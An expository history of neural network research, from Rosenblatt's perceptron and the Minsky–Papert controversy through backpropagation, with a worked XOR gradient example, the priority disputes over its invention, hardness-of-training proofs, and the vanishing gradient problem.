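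His last large project was Tobermory, a machine meant to recognise speech and named after a talking cat in a story by Saki. It had four layers and 12,000 magnetic-core weights, and filled a room. According to Liu, by the time Tobermory was finished in 1967, ordinary computers could simulate such a network faster than the special hardware could run it. Richard O'Brien, a colleague at Cornell, remembered a grander plan in which the machine would see and hear a mouse run across the room and say aloud what it was.

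The Office of Naval Research (ONR) was Rosenblatt's main supporter. Marvin Denicoff, an official there, told Olazaran that ONR grants were around $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands of dollars or millions. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to get larger sums well before *Perceptrons* came out. Marshall Yovits, who had arranged the original ONR funding, doubted that more money would have helped and thought a large machine "would have been pointless". Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in July 1971.

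### The judgement that more layers would be "sterile"

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) call most earlier writing about perceptrons "without scientific value". But they also say that the solemn experts who complained about exaggerated claims in the early days of computing research were more wrong than the enthusiasts. They give their opinion of networks with several trained layers in one short passage near the end, on pages 231 and 232.

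Minsky and Papert start the passage by praising the perceptron for its linearity, its learning theorem and its simplicity as a form of parallel computation. They see "no reason to suppose that any of these virtues carry over" to networks with many layers. They then call it "an important research problem" to explain or reject their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They add that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem for multilayer machines, or a deep reason why nobody had managed to find one.

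They offer no proof or experiment to support this judgement, and the remark about virtues is also a weak argument. A multilayer network has to lose linearity, because extra layers add nothing to what a purely linear network can compute. This makes the mathematics harder but doesn't show that the machine is any worse. Losing the learning theorem was more serious, because it was the only guarantee that training would succeed, and all three groups had failed to find a replacement.

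Minsky and Papert imagined two possible outcomes, both of them theorems. They didn't mention a training method that usually works but has no guarantee, such as backpropagation. By "sterile" they may therefore have mainly meant that multilayer networks would yield little good theory, though most readers took it as a prediction about what the machines could do. Olazaran thinks they called for research as a kind of insurance in case somebody later found a learning method. Even so, the passage plainly leaves the question open.

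### Replies and motives

The main reply from Rosenblatt's side was a 1970 review by David Block, a mathematician at Cornell who had worked on the perceptron. Block pointed out that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, and can hardly tell which of the two spirals on the book's cover is connected. Rosenblatt wanted to approximate human perception, so Block saw little harm in a machine that shared the weaknesses of human perception. This is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of perception, but it wouldn't have helped an engineer who needed to separate overlapping objects, a problem the SRI group had singled out in its experiments.

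Block's other argument was that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for "the final structure". Nobody in the field regarded the simple perceptron as typical, and Block was more interested in networks with several layers and feedback. But he admitted that work on perceptrons with more layers "has been difficult" and could only say that they might have rich possibilities once the mathematics improved. Neither side had proof about hidden layers, but recent failed training schemes favoured Minsky and Papert's pessimistic hunch, at least as a guide to the next few years.

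In a 1988 essay reproduced by Daily Papert, Papert admitted to "some hostility" and said that he and Minsky were driven partly by seeing money and effort "being dissipated" on practical applications that he considered misguided. But he said their main motivation was more fundamental. They wanted to move from asking whether neural networks were good to asking what they were good for, which meant studying why some tasks are much harder than others for a given machine. He wrote that more than half of their book presents findings in the perceptron's favour. He blamed its reception on a habit in AI of looking for one universal mechanism, which led people to treat any limit as a verdict on the whole approach.

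The book's theorems fit this account well, since many of them show that a task is easier than one might expect. But Papert was writing after neural networks had become popular again, when he had good reason to distance himself from their earlier rejection. Minsky had sounded different in a 1981 magazine profile, saying that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 "but our book put a stop to those".

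### What caused the collapse

The book appeared too late for the simplest version of Minsky's boast to be true. Widrow had moved to other work by the mid-1960s, and the Minos contract ended more than three years before the book was published. But Minsky had been making his arguments long before then. In 1961 he wrote that randomly wired perceptrons could probably never recognise figures with two separate parts. He argued with Rosenblatt at conferences and was an occasional consultant to SRI, where Rosen remembered that he "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". So Minsky may well have helped to discourage the groups in person. The book is a better explanation for why so few people took up the subject in the 1970s than for why these groups left it.

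The best-supported explanation is that researchers could not train hidden layers. In interviews given in 1989 or later, Widrow, Nilsson and Rosen all described this as a major obstacle. The success of backpropagation might have made the problem seem larger in their memories, but Hawkins had said the same in print in 1961, and Nilsson in 1965.

ARPA's funding explains researchers' move to symbolic AI better than it explains why they gave up on hidden layers. ARPA supported the leading centres of symbolic AI and gave them computers that the SRI group lacked for most of the Minos project. It also helped fund Minsky and Papert's work on perceptrons, as their 1967 paper acknowledges, through ONR contracts. Minsky later dismissed the story about ARPA as "just a myth" and said the real problem was a lack of good ideas. He was not a neutral witness, but what Widrow and Rosen said about their own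 work largely supports him.

Cuts in military research funding came too late to have started the decline. Growth in American science funding slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment, which required military research to have a direct military purpose, applied to the 1970 budget. O'Brien said that Rosenblatt lost grants worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year because of the amendment. That is far more than the ONR grants Denicoff described, perhaps because Rosenblatt also ran experiments on memory in rats and had an astronomy project. These cuts can only account for his last years.

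Many short histories blame Rosenblatt's publicity. At a press event in July 1958, an IBM computer simulating a perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and got 97 of 100 trials correct. The *New York Times* reported that the navy expected the machine's successors to walk, talk, reproduce and be conscious. Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had encouraged them. That summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control", although the perceptron's learning rule needs someone to supply the correct answers.

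The publicity annoyed other researchers, but it also attracted support, and both the SRI and Stanford projects started after it. Symbolic AI received similar publicity, but it had other results to show, and exaggeration alone evidently didn't destroy it. In 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article about Shakey that quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said so, and Rosen thought the article contained a lot of rubbish but had brought the project welcome attention.

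And symbolic AI did have results. Berkeley (1997), in *A Revisionist History of Connectionism*, points to programs such as STUDENT, which solved algebra problems stated in a restricted form of English. Minsky's 1966 claim that STUDENT "understands English" was a large exaggeration, but neural networks had produced nothing as impressive.

Olazaran argues that people read the book as a refutation of neural networks only because the contest was already nearly over. By 1969, two of the three groups that could have answered it had left the field, and the third was isolated and short of money. Readers therefore treated theorems about one trained layer, together with an intuitive judgement about several, as proof that the whole approach had failed. In a later journal article, *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) attributes this "official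 interpretation" to the rise of symbolic AI as an established field with its own funding and authority.

This fits the dates better than the story that the book made researchers give up. But Olazaran goes further and treats a scientific dispute as won by whichever side gathers more allies, with neither side technically superior until the dispute is settled. The interviews in the thesis point to a more technical explanation. Widrow badly wanted a training rule for two layers, and Rosen's group had more than five years of army funding to look for one, but neither found a method that worked in general. Their failure was a good reason to try something else for a while, but not to believe that nobody would ever succeed. Olazaran's account is most convincing on how that belief spread.

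### The story about exclusive or

According to the popular account, Minsky and Papert showed that a perceptron could not compute XOR, and researchers then abandoned neural networks. Lehigh University's online exhibit *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry* names XOR as one of the main flaws Minsky and Papert identified and says their critiques made the field unpopular for a time. Berkeley cites a 1990 textbook in which Robert Hecht-Nielsen also emphasizes XOR.

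Liu argues that this can't be what happened. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function. Minsky's own doctoral thesis of 1954 contained many networks built for particular functions, and electrical engineers were studying threshold units as circuit components. None of these people would have been surprised by XOR in 1969, and Hawkins had already used it as a textbook case.

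Historians also disagree about how hostile the two camps were. Berkeley thinks the conflict is mostly a later invention, and notes that Minsky built a neural network machine in 1951 and was still publishing proofs about networks in 1972. Minsky clearly stayed interested in the subject, but Rosenblatt wrote in 1962 of a controversy over the value of the perceptron, and Papert's admission of hostility is strong evidence that there was some.

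Liu suggests that the XOR story has lasted because it leads to the harder question of where hidden units come from. Adding one that solves XOR is easy, but a critic could object to each way of producing it. If the designer chose its weights by hand, the machine hadn't learned them. If the wiring was random, larger problems would need far too many units. If a training rule had found the weights, it was probably one of the procedures that Widrow and Rosenblatt had tried, which had to be readjusted for each new problem.

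## Backpropagation and its first critics

Widrow was right that backpropagation would not have worked on his units. As the mango example showed, a slight change to a weight almost never alters a threshold unit's output. Any slope calculated through such a unit is zero, except at the jump from 0 to 1, where it is infinite.

For a single unit, Widrow and Hoff avoided the problem by measuring the error before the threshold. That requires a target for the unit's total, which nobody can specify for a hidden unit. Removing the thresholds doesn't help, because several linear layers can compute only what one can. The sigmoid is smooth but nonlinear, and its slope is easy to calculate as h(1 − h), where h is the unit's output.

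### One hidden layer, worked backwards

A simple example is a network with two inputs, two hidden units, A and B, and one output unit. Unit A adds its weighted inputs and its bias, and its output, h_A, is the sigmoid of that total. Unit B computes its output, h_B, in the same way. The output unit's total is s = v_A·h_A + v_B·h_B + c, where v_A and v_B are weights and c is a bias. Its output, y, is the sigmoid of s, and the loss is (y − t)², where t is the label.

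By the chain rule, when one quantity affects another through several steps, the slopes of the steps multiply. As with the single mango unit, the loss therefore changes with s at the rate

D = 2(y − t) × y(1 − y).

This number is the output unit's error signal. A small increase in v_A raises s by h_A times as much, so the slope for v_A is D × h_A. The slope for c is D.

For the hidden unit, the calculation goes back one more step. A small rise in A's total changes h_A at the rate h_A(1 − h_A), and a change in h_A alters s at the rate v_A. Unit A's error signal is therefore

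D_A = D × v_A × h_A(1 − h_A).

The slope for each of A's input weights is D_A times the input it multiplies, and the slope for A's bias is D_A. If a hidden unit feeds several later units, its error signal is the sum of the contributions passed back from those units. A network with more hidden layers repeats this step for each hidden layer.

The factor v_A deals with the problem that Widrow could not solve. If A's output weight is negative, A's error signal has the opposite sign, so A changes in the opposite direction. The weight's current value is the correct one to use, even though it may itself need correcting, because a slope only describes what a small change does while everything else stays fixed. The same step also adjusts v_A.

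### A worked example

The hardest case in XOR is when both inputs are 1 and the answer should be 0. With the starting weights in the table below, A's total is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.5 and its output is 0.622. B's total is 0.3 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.0 and its output is 0.731. The output unit's total is 0.8 × 0.622 − 0.4 × 0.731 + 0.1 = 0.306, which gives an output of 0.576 and a loss of 0.332. The network gets this case wrong because its output is above one half.

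In the backward pass, the output unit's error signal is 2 × 0.576 × 0.576 × 0.424 = 0.281. Unit A's is 0.281 × 0.8 × 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.053, and unit B's is 0.281 × (−0.4) × 0.731 × 0.269 = −0.022. Both inputs are 1, so each hidden unit's two input weights have the same slope as its bias.

| Weight | Start | Slope | After one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to A | 0.6 | 0.053 | 0.547 |
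| Second input to A | 0.4 | 0.053 | 0.347 |
| Bias of A | −0.5 | 0.053 | −0.553 |
| First input to B | 0.3 | −0.022 | 0.322 |
| Second input to B | 0.9 | −0.022 | 0.922 |
| Bias of B | −0.2 | −0.022 | −0.178 |
| A to output | 0.8 | 0.175 | 0.625 |
| B to output | −0.4 | 0.206 | −0.606 |
| Bias of output | 0.1 | 0.281 | −0.181 |

A small change to one weight confirms the calculation. Raising the weight between the first input and A from 0.60 to 0.61, with the other weights unchanged, raises the loss from 0.33154 to 0.33207. Dividing the rise of 0.00053 by the change of 0.01 gives 0.053 per unit of weight, which matches the table.

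After the full step, the network's output for this example falls from 0.576 to 0.434, so its answer is now correct. But the step also lowers the output for inputs 1 and 0 from 0.577 to 0.452, which makes that answer wrong, because it should be 1. This kind of interference between examples is part of why such a tiny problem can take hundreds of rounds.

The check above needed an extra forward pass for one weight, so finding all nine slopes that way would take nine extra passes. Backpropagation finds them all in one backward pass, which Rumelhart and colleagues note takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Its advantage therefore grows with the number of weights. For the 2012 image-recognition network, which had 60 million weights, changing each weight separately would take 60 million extra passes per example.

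Minsky had once tried estimating slopes slowly, one per cycle, with an unpublished "jitters" machine that changed selected variables and observed the result. Paul Werbos describes the machine in a passage quoted in *backstory of backpropagation*, which draws on published interviews with the people involved. Werbos believed that the machine's failure put Minsky off this whole family of methods.

### Who invented it

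Control engineers used a similar calculation first. Control theory deals with problems such as how hard to press a car's accelerator at each moment to arrive on time without wasting fuel. The effect of pressing it now depends on everything that happens afterwards, so engineers calculate from the end of the journey back to the start. Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) credits Henry J. Kelley with a precursor of backpropagation in 1960. The control methods of that decade passed slopes from each stage to the one just before it. They did not allow for connections that skip stages and did not save work where connections were missing.

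Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method behind backpropagation in 1970, in a Finnish master's thesis about how rounding errors build up in long computations. The thesis did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out a version for multilayer networks in about 1971 by trying to turn Freud's idea of psychic energy into equations. His 1974 thesis applied the method mainly to a model for forecasting nationalism, and in 1982 he published a proposal to use it to train neural networks.

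David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, found backpropagation independently in 1982 while trying to extend Widrow and Hoff's rule to hidden layers. He published it in 1986 with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. In their chapter, they also credit David Parker and Yann LeCun with similar work in 1985.

Schmidhuber, whose own research group features prominently in his history, complains that several authors who republished backpropagation in the 1980s failed to cite the earlier work, even in later surveys. He rejects the defence that the method is only Leibniz's chain rule of 1676, because there are many inefficient ways to apply the rule to a large network and Linnainmaa published the efficient one. Schmidhuber describes the 1986 work as an experimental analysis of a known method.

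The argument became public again when Hinton won the 2019 Honda Prize and Schmidhuber objected to the credit Hinton received for backpropagation. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) quotes Hinton's reply: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." Rumelhart had said in a 1995 interview that his group did not know of any precursors and perhaps should have searched harder. He considered their discovery one of at least three independent ones.

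Schmidhuber is right about the dates, and the missing citations were a fault, at least in surveys written after the earlier work had become known. How much credit Werbos deserves is less clear. *backstory of backpropagation* credits him as the true originator, because he had the idea early and later researchers took it up from him. But *Who invented backpropagation?*, an online forum post, describes the 1974 thesis as containing only some preliminary discussion of neural networks. None of this takes much away from the 1986 experiments, because Linnainmaa had shown how to compute the slopes but not that following them would produce useful hidden units.

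Schmidhuber also claims more broadly that researchers had solved the problem of training hidden layers before *Perceptrons* appeared. In 1965, Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, published a method that builds a network one layer at a time. It fits each new layer by regression, then uses separate examples to remove units that don't help. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers. Shun-ichi Amari proposed training all layers together by stochastic gradient descent in 1967, and he and a student trained a network with two adjustable layers on classes that no straight line could separate.

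The claim that nobody had an efficient way to train hidden units was true of the three American groups but too strong as a claim about researchers worldwide. Ivakhnenko's method avoids the credit assignment problem by fitting each layer directly to the correct answers, without sending errors back through later layers. Amari's work was closer to what Widrow wanted. Schmidhuber notes, however, that backpropagation is generally more efficient for learning from labelled examples.

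### Why the early versions found no audience

Early accounts of backpropagation went unnoticed partly through accidents of publication. Few neural network researchers were likely to come across a Finnish thesis on rounding errors. In 1975 Werbos gave a copy of his own thesis, *Beyond Regression*, to Laveen Kanal, an expert on pattern recognition, who lost it under other papers and later wondered whether he would have noticed it if the title had mentioned neural networks. When Werbos described the method in a 1978 article, the appendix explaining how to carry it out was cut because of page limits.

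But several people who did hear about backpropagation rejected it. Werbos recalled that Minsky refused to support him in the early 1970s on the grounds that everybody knew a neuron produces only 1s and 0s, and that a smooth unit would contradict the biologists. About a decade later, Hinton asked his students for a volunteer to program the method. They thought it was ridiculous for neurons to send each other real numbers, so he spent a weekend writing the program himself.

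Hinton had needed persuading too. When Rumelhart explained the idea to him in 1982, he first objected that identical hidden units would receive identical error signals and so never become different. This is true if all the weights start equal, but starting with small random weights solves the problem. He then said that training was bound to get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere, so the method was hardly worth investigating. Minsky told Olazaran that he had ignored Werbos's idea for a similar reason. Neither had tested this objection on a range of problems, and it later turned out to be a poor guide to how small networks behave.

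Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network of randomly switching two-state units he had developed with Terrence Sejnowski. Its learning rule was mathematically elegant but extremely slow. After trying to improve it for more than a year, he went back to backpropagation in something like desperation. He nearly gave up again after his first test, because the hidden units had not formed the neat binary codes he expected. Then he looked at the error and saw it was zero. Sejnowski, who had tried backpropagation straight after Rumelhart showed it to him in 1983, found it about ten times faster than the Boltzmann machine.

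### What the 1986 experiments showed

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had expected local minima to be a serious obstacle, and they describe their main experimental result as a discovery about them. They trained networks on XOR hundreds of times and reported only two failures. Both failed runs used two hidden units and ended with the same weights, which gave an output of 0.5 for two of the four input patterns. *Learning XOR* (Bland, 1998) later found that the loss for this network has exactly sixteen minima, all of them solutions, so the two runs must have stalled on something other than a local minimum.

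Learning was slow. One successful network needed 558 sweeps through the four patterns, or 2,232 presentations. It had a single hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output, like the hand-built network shown earlier. Extra hidden units made training faster. In tests by Yves Chauvin, a student in the group, the average number of presentations needed fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32. Rumelhart and colleagues saw the same effect in nearly all their simulations.

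Rumelhart and colleagues also trained networks on parity with up to eight inputs. With four inputs and four hidden units, one network needed 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns, or 45,200 in total. Its hidden units learned to count, as in Minsky and Papert's parity network described earlier, but they counted zeros instead of ones. The researchers said they had not thought of this solution before the network found it.

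Another network was trained to detect whether a string of six zeros and ones reads the same in both directions. It learned the task with only two hidden units, after 1,208 presentations of each of the 64 possible strings. In each hidden unit, the weights on mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the weighted inputs from a symmetric string summed to zero. The three pairs of weights were in the ratio 1:2:4, which prevented any asymmetric string from summing to zero.

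Backpropagation regularly failed at one task, adding two two-digit binary numbers with only two hidden units. In about half the runs, a hidden unit took on the wrong role and the network never recovered. With a third hidden unit, the network learned the task every time.

In most of these experiments the network saw every possible input during training, so the results do not show whether it could handle new ones. Rumelhart and colleagues admitted that small networks sometimes found solutions that did not generalise. They did test generalisation with sequences of two letters followed by four digits, in which the letters determined the digits. A network trained on 20 of the 25 sequences completed four of the other five correctly, and a second network with different starting weights completed all five correctly.

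The best-known test of generalisation appeared in a shorter paper that the same three researchers published in *Nature* in 1986. The test used two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each containing twelve people. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to name the right relatives. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input revealed anyone's nationality or age. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 facts, the network got the remaining four right. One hidden unit distinguished English people from Italian ones, and another responded to a person's generation. Four test cases are very few, but these hidden units were good evidence that backpropagation could find useful features nobody had put in by hand.

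Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that they had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge and that the pessimism about multilayer machines "was misplaced". They conceded that their method was not guaranteed to solve every solvable problem and that they had not yet tried many very complex ones. Their experiments were enough to refute the judgment that the extension to multilayer machines was "sterile", since one productive method refutes it, but they could not show how well the method would work on larger problems.

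### The objections of 1988

Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988 with a new prologue and epilogue. Papert summarised their technical argument in an essay the same year, reproduced by Daily Papert. He suggested that the new theories might rest "on quicksand". The experiments were all toy problems, he wrote, and no theory showed that the results would hold at a realistic size. He and Minsky expected networks to scale very badly, as brute-force search programs do.

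Papert used the 2,232 presentations for XOR as his example. A network learns to answer yes to the inputs 1 and 0, or to the inputs 0 and 1, much more easily than it learns to do both. He saw this as a mild case of the added difficulty of combining easy tasks, which *Perceptrons* had proved can be arbitrarily large for networks with one trained layer. Papert argued that researchers should assume the new networks face such difficulties until somebody shows otherwise, though he did not claim that the theorem carried over to them.

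Papert also dismissed the idea that faster computers explained the revival, arguing that the published demonstrations "could have been done in 1970 with ease". This is true of XOR, because each presentation takes only a few dozen arithmetic steps. Papert's claim seems to conflict with Minsky's comment to Olazaran that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for backpropagation. The two are consistent if Minsky had useful problems in mind and Papert meant only the published demonstrations.

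Minsky and Papert's second complaint in the epilogue was that backpropagation is just a way of computing a gradient, so it has all the usual weaknesses of hill-climbing, which can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. They thought many people in the field had mistaken it for a new kind of learning that avoided these weaknesses. This was unfair to Rumelhart and colleagues, who call the method gradient descent in their chapter and list the same weaknesses. But the basic point was correct. Backpropagation had no guarantee like the perceptron convergence theorem, and in general it still has none.

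Minsky and Papert also suspected that smoothing the threshold might have a large and avoidable disadvantage. They suggested instead calculating how much each weight would have to change to push a unit's total across its threshold. Their method is close to the Madaline rule, which Widrow's group had been unable to extend to two adjustable layers, so it was not obviously better.

The symmetry network shows why the worry about scaling was reasonable. With six inputs, its largest weights are four times its smallest. With 100 inputs, the same design would have 50 mirror-image pairs, and its largest weights would have to be 2⁴⁹ times its smallest, or more than 500 trillion times. A larger hidden layer removes this problem. Two hidden units per pair can detect any mismatch, so 100 hidden units with ordinary weights are enough. However, training might not find those weights, and it could not cover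 every possible string, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

The critics' warning proved right for parity. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks to compute it for eight inputs, but training stalled at about 30 inputs in the 2017 experiments by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. But parity is an extreme case because changing any single input reverses the answer, whereas small changes to a photograph or speech recording usually leave the answer unchanged.

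The complaint about toy problems did not last long. Sejnowski used backpropagation to train NETtalk, a network with 18,629 weights that learned to read English text aloud. In 1989, LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten digits from American postal codes, and it misread about 5% of digits it had not seen. In its early layers, units that received input from different parts of the image had to share weights. Rumelhart's group had used this arrangement in 1986 for a network that distinguished the letters T and C wherever they appeared.

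The digit reader is also a good test of Minsky's remark to Olazaran that backpropagation typically takes 100,000 repetitions and "cannot learn anything difficult". Reading strangers' handwriting was certainly difficult by the standards of 1989. Training took about 168,000 presentations, so Minsky's figure was, if anything, too low. But each training digit was presented only 23 times, far fewer than the 558 sweeps for XOR, because what the network learned from one handwritten 7 also helped with the others.

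Neither NETtalk nor the digit reader answered the objection about scaling. Digits are small, simple images, and success on them did not show that the same method could train much deeper networks or recognise ordinary photographs. In his review *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, Hinton acknowledged that gradient-descent methods worked well on small tasks but still needed to learn faster and generalise better to handle larger, more realistic ones.

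## Why networks with many layers would not train

While Hinton was asking for faster training methods, other researchers asked whether a fast method could exist at all. In 1987, J. Stephen Judd studied a basic version of the question, which is whether a given network has any weights that produce the right output for every example in a labelled set. Judd proved that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked fast, meaning in time that grows only like a fixed power of the problem's size. But a fast method for finding solutions would also give a fast method for a huge class of other problems, including many for which researchers have sought one for decades without success. Most computer scientists therefore believe that no such method exists.

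Judd's networks had irregular connections and grew with the number of inputs, so their odd design might have made them hard to train. Blum and Rivest ruled this out in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* by proving that training a very simple network is also NP-complete.

### A hard problem for three units

Blum and Rivest's network has any number of inputs, each 0 or 1. Two hidden threshold units receive all the inputs and feed one output threshold unit. The proof turns set splitting, a problem already known to be NP-complete, into a set of training examples. In set splitting, the task is to divide items into two groups so that none of the listed subsets falls entirely within one group.

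Each item gets one input. The pattern with no 1s is labeled 1, and every pattern with a single 1 is labeled 0. Each listed subset adds a pattern that has 1s for exactly its members and is also labeled 1.

Suppose there are three items and the listed subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Putting items 1 and 3 in one group and item 2 in the other solves the puzzle, and this grouping also gives the weights. The first hidden unit has a weight of −1 for each item in the first group, a weight of 3 (the number of items) for the other item, and a bias of 0.5. The second hidden unit's weights and bias follow the same rule for the second group. The output unit fires only if both hidden units fire.

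| Inputs | Label | Total at first hidden unit | Total at second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The proof also works in reverse. If suitable weights exist, at least one hidden unit must stay silent for each single item, so the items can be sorted into two groups according to which unit is silent. Suppose one group contained every member of a listed subset. That group's unit fires when every input is 0, so its bias is positive, but any one member is enough to bring its total to zero or below. All the members together would push the total lower still, and the unit would stay silent for a pattern with the label 1. This contradicts the assumption that the weights are suitable, so no listed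 subset can fall entirely in one group.

The argument so far assumes that the output unit fires only when both hidden units fire. Blum and Rivest added three inputs and six examples that rule out the other possibilities. A fast method that found suitable weights for these three units whenever such weights exist would therefore also solve set splitting quickly.

### What the proof leaves open

The result applies to every training method, so it goes further than Minsky and Papert's complaint about hill-climbing. But as a worst-case result, it shows only that some training sets are hard, not how often photographs or speech recordings produce them.

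The result also assumes a fixed network. Blum and Rivest proved a similar result for a network whose output unit computes the XOR of two hidden units, then showed that changing the network avoids the difficulty. The XOR depends on whether the two hidden totals have opposite signs, that is, on whether their product is negative. Multiplying out that product gives a weighted sum of single inputs and products of pairs of inputs, so a perceptron that also receives the product of every pair can compute the same function. Linear programming, a standard method, finds its weights in polynomial time. For 100 inputs, the perceptron needs about 5,000 extra features.

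Adding hidden units can also remove the difficulty. A threshold unit fires for only one pattern if its weights are 1 where the pattern has a 1 and −1 where it has a 0, and its threshold is just below the number of 1s. A network with one such hidden unit for each example labelled 1 fits any consistent training set without a search, but it has only memorised the examples.

Accepting some errors helps less in the worst case. Judd showed that the problem stays NP-complete even if the network has to get only two-thirds of the examples right. Using smooth units does not generally remove the difficulty either. Blum and Rivest left the sigmoid case open, and later proofs showed that training is also hard with some continuous activation functions. Abrahamsen and colleagues showed in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that deciding whether any weights bring the total error below a given value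 is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That is probably harder than any NP-complete problem. Training got much better in practice over the same decades in which these hardness results accumulated, which suggests that the worst case is a poor guide to how hard training usually is.

### Local minima and saddle points

Worry about local minima had put both Hinton and Minsky off backpropagation. Drawings encourage this worry, because they can show only one or two weights, and a random curve over a single weight has plenty of dips. A point where the gradient is zero is a local minimum only if the loss curves upwards in every independent direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve upwards or downwards, this would happen one time in four with two directions and about one time in 10³⁰ with a hundred. Nearly all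 the other points would be saddle points, where the loss still falls in at least one direction.

The directions in a real network are not independent coin tosses, so Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, started from a result in statistical physics about random surfaces with many dimensions. On these surfaces, a point of zero gradient with an error far above the lowest possible almost certainly has some downward directions. Nearly all local minima have errors close to the lowest.

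Dauphin and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks on handwritten digits and photographs, all shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They then looked for points of zero gradient with Newton's method, which converges to saddle points as readily as to minima. Points with higher error had a larger share of directions in which the error decreased, as the theory predicts.

Saddle points can still slow training. Gradient descent moves away from them, but the surface nearby is so flat that training may appear to have stopped for a long time. This could be what happened in the two failed XOR runs of 1986, since that network's loss has no bad minima. Dauphin and colleagues designed a method that takes larger steps in flat directions, and tried it on a network with seven hidden layers that had to reproduce images of digits. Stochastic gradient descent had stalled at an error of 1.0. The new method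 reduced the error to 0.57, compared with a previous best of 0.69. This rules out a bad local minimum as the cause of the stall, but doesn't prove that the cause was a saddle point, because larger steps would also help on an ordinary plateau.

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tested more directly whether the starting point matters. They trained 1,000 networks from random starting weights, again on 10-by-10 digits, each with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 units. Small networks often ended with a high loss. As the hidden layer grew, the final losses became more alike, even after they were rescaled to allow for the lower average loss of large networks.

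Choromanska and colleagues' theoretical explanation is weaker than this experiment. They treat the loss as the energy of a spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet. This requires assuming, for example, that every path through the network starts from its own independent input, although in a real network all the paths from one input share its value. They call some of their assumptions "possibly unrealistic", and *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) calls them "very strong".

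The experiment helps explain why the fear of local minima lasted so long. Researchers in the late 1980s used small networks, which did give unreliable results, and they wrongly expected larger networks to be worse. Many of them moved to methods whose loss has no bad minima.

Choromanska and colleagues also found that, in their model, reaching the lowest loss takes exponentially long. They argue that this hardly matters, because training loss predicts performance on new examples less well as networks grow. The correlation between the two fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500. A network can therefore be easy to train well even when, as the NP-completeness results suggest, training it perfectly is infeasible. But these experiments used tiny images and networks with one hidden layer, so they don't show whether the same is true with twenty layers.

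### How the error signal fades

Deep networks have a separate problem. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a weight and by the slope of a unit's activation function. In a chain with one unit per layer, the signal that arrives after L layers is the original signal multiplied by

(w₁ × slope₁) × (w₂ × slope₂) × … × (w_L × slope_L).

A sigmoid's slope is h(1 − h), where h is its output, and is never more than 0.25. If all the weights are 1, ten layers multiply the gradient by at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. A weight near the input then changes about a million times more slowly than one near the output, which is called the vanishing gradient problem.

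Larger weights don't reliably solve the problem, because they also push the unit's total towards the flat ends of the sigmoid. Suppose a unit has no bias and receives an input of 0.5. With a weight of 1, its factor in the product is 0.235. A weight of 3 raises the factor to 0.447, but a weight of 10 lowers it to 0.066. A well-chosen bias can keep the total in the steep part, but the same bias has to work for every example. A larger step size doesn't help either, because it speeds up every layer equally and leaves the early layers just as far behind.

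If the factors are larger than 1, the signal grows instead. Fifty factors of 1.5 multiply it by more than 600 million, which makes training unstable. The product of the factors in a deep network therefore has to stay close to 1, and ordinary training does nothing to keep it there.

Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's in Munich, worked this out for recurrent networks, which have looped connections that carry information from one step of a sequence to the next. Backpropagation treats each time step as another layer with the same weights, so a network that processes 100 symbols is equivalent to one with 100 layers.

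In his German diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* (1991), Hochreiter estimated how large the factors were in practice. The units' outputs mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.8, which gave an average slope of 0.22. The starting weights had an average size of 0.1. Each step along a path therefore multiplied the signal by about 0.022, and nine steps shrank it to roughly a millionth of a billionth of its original size.

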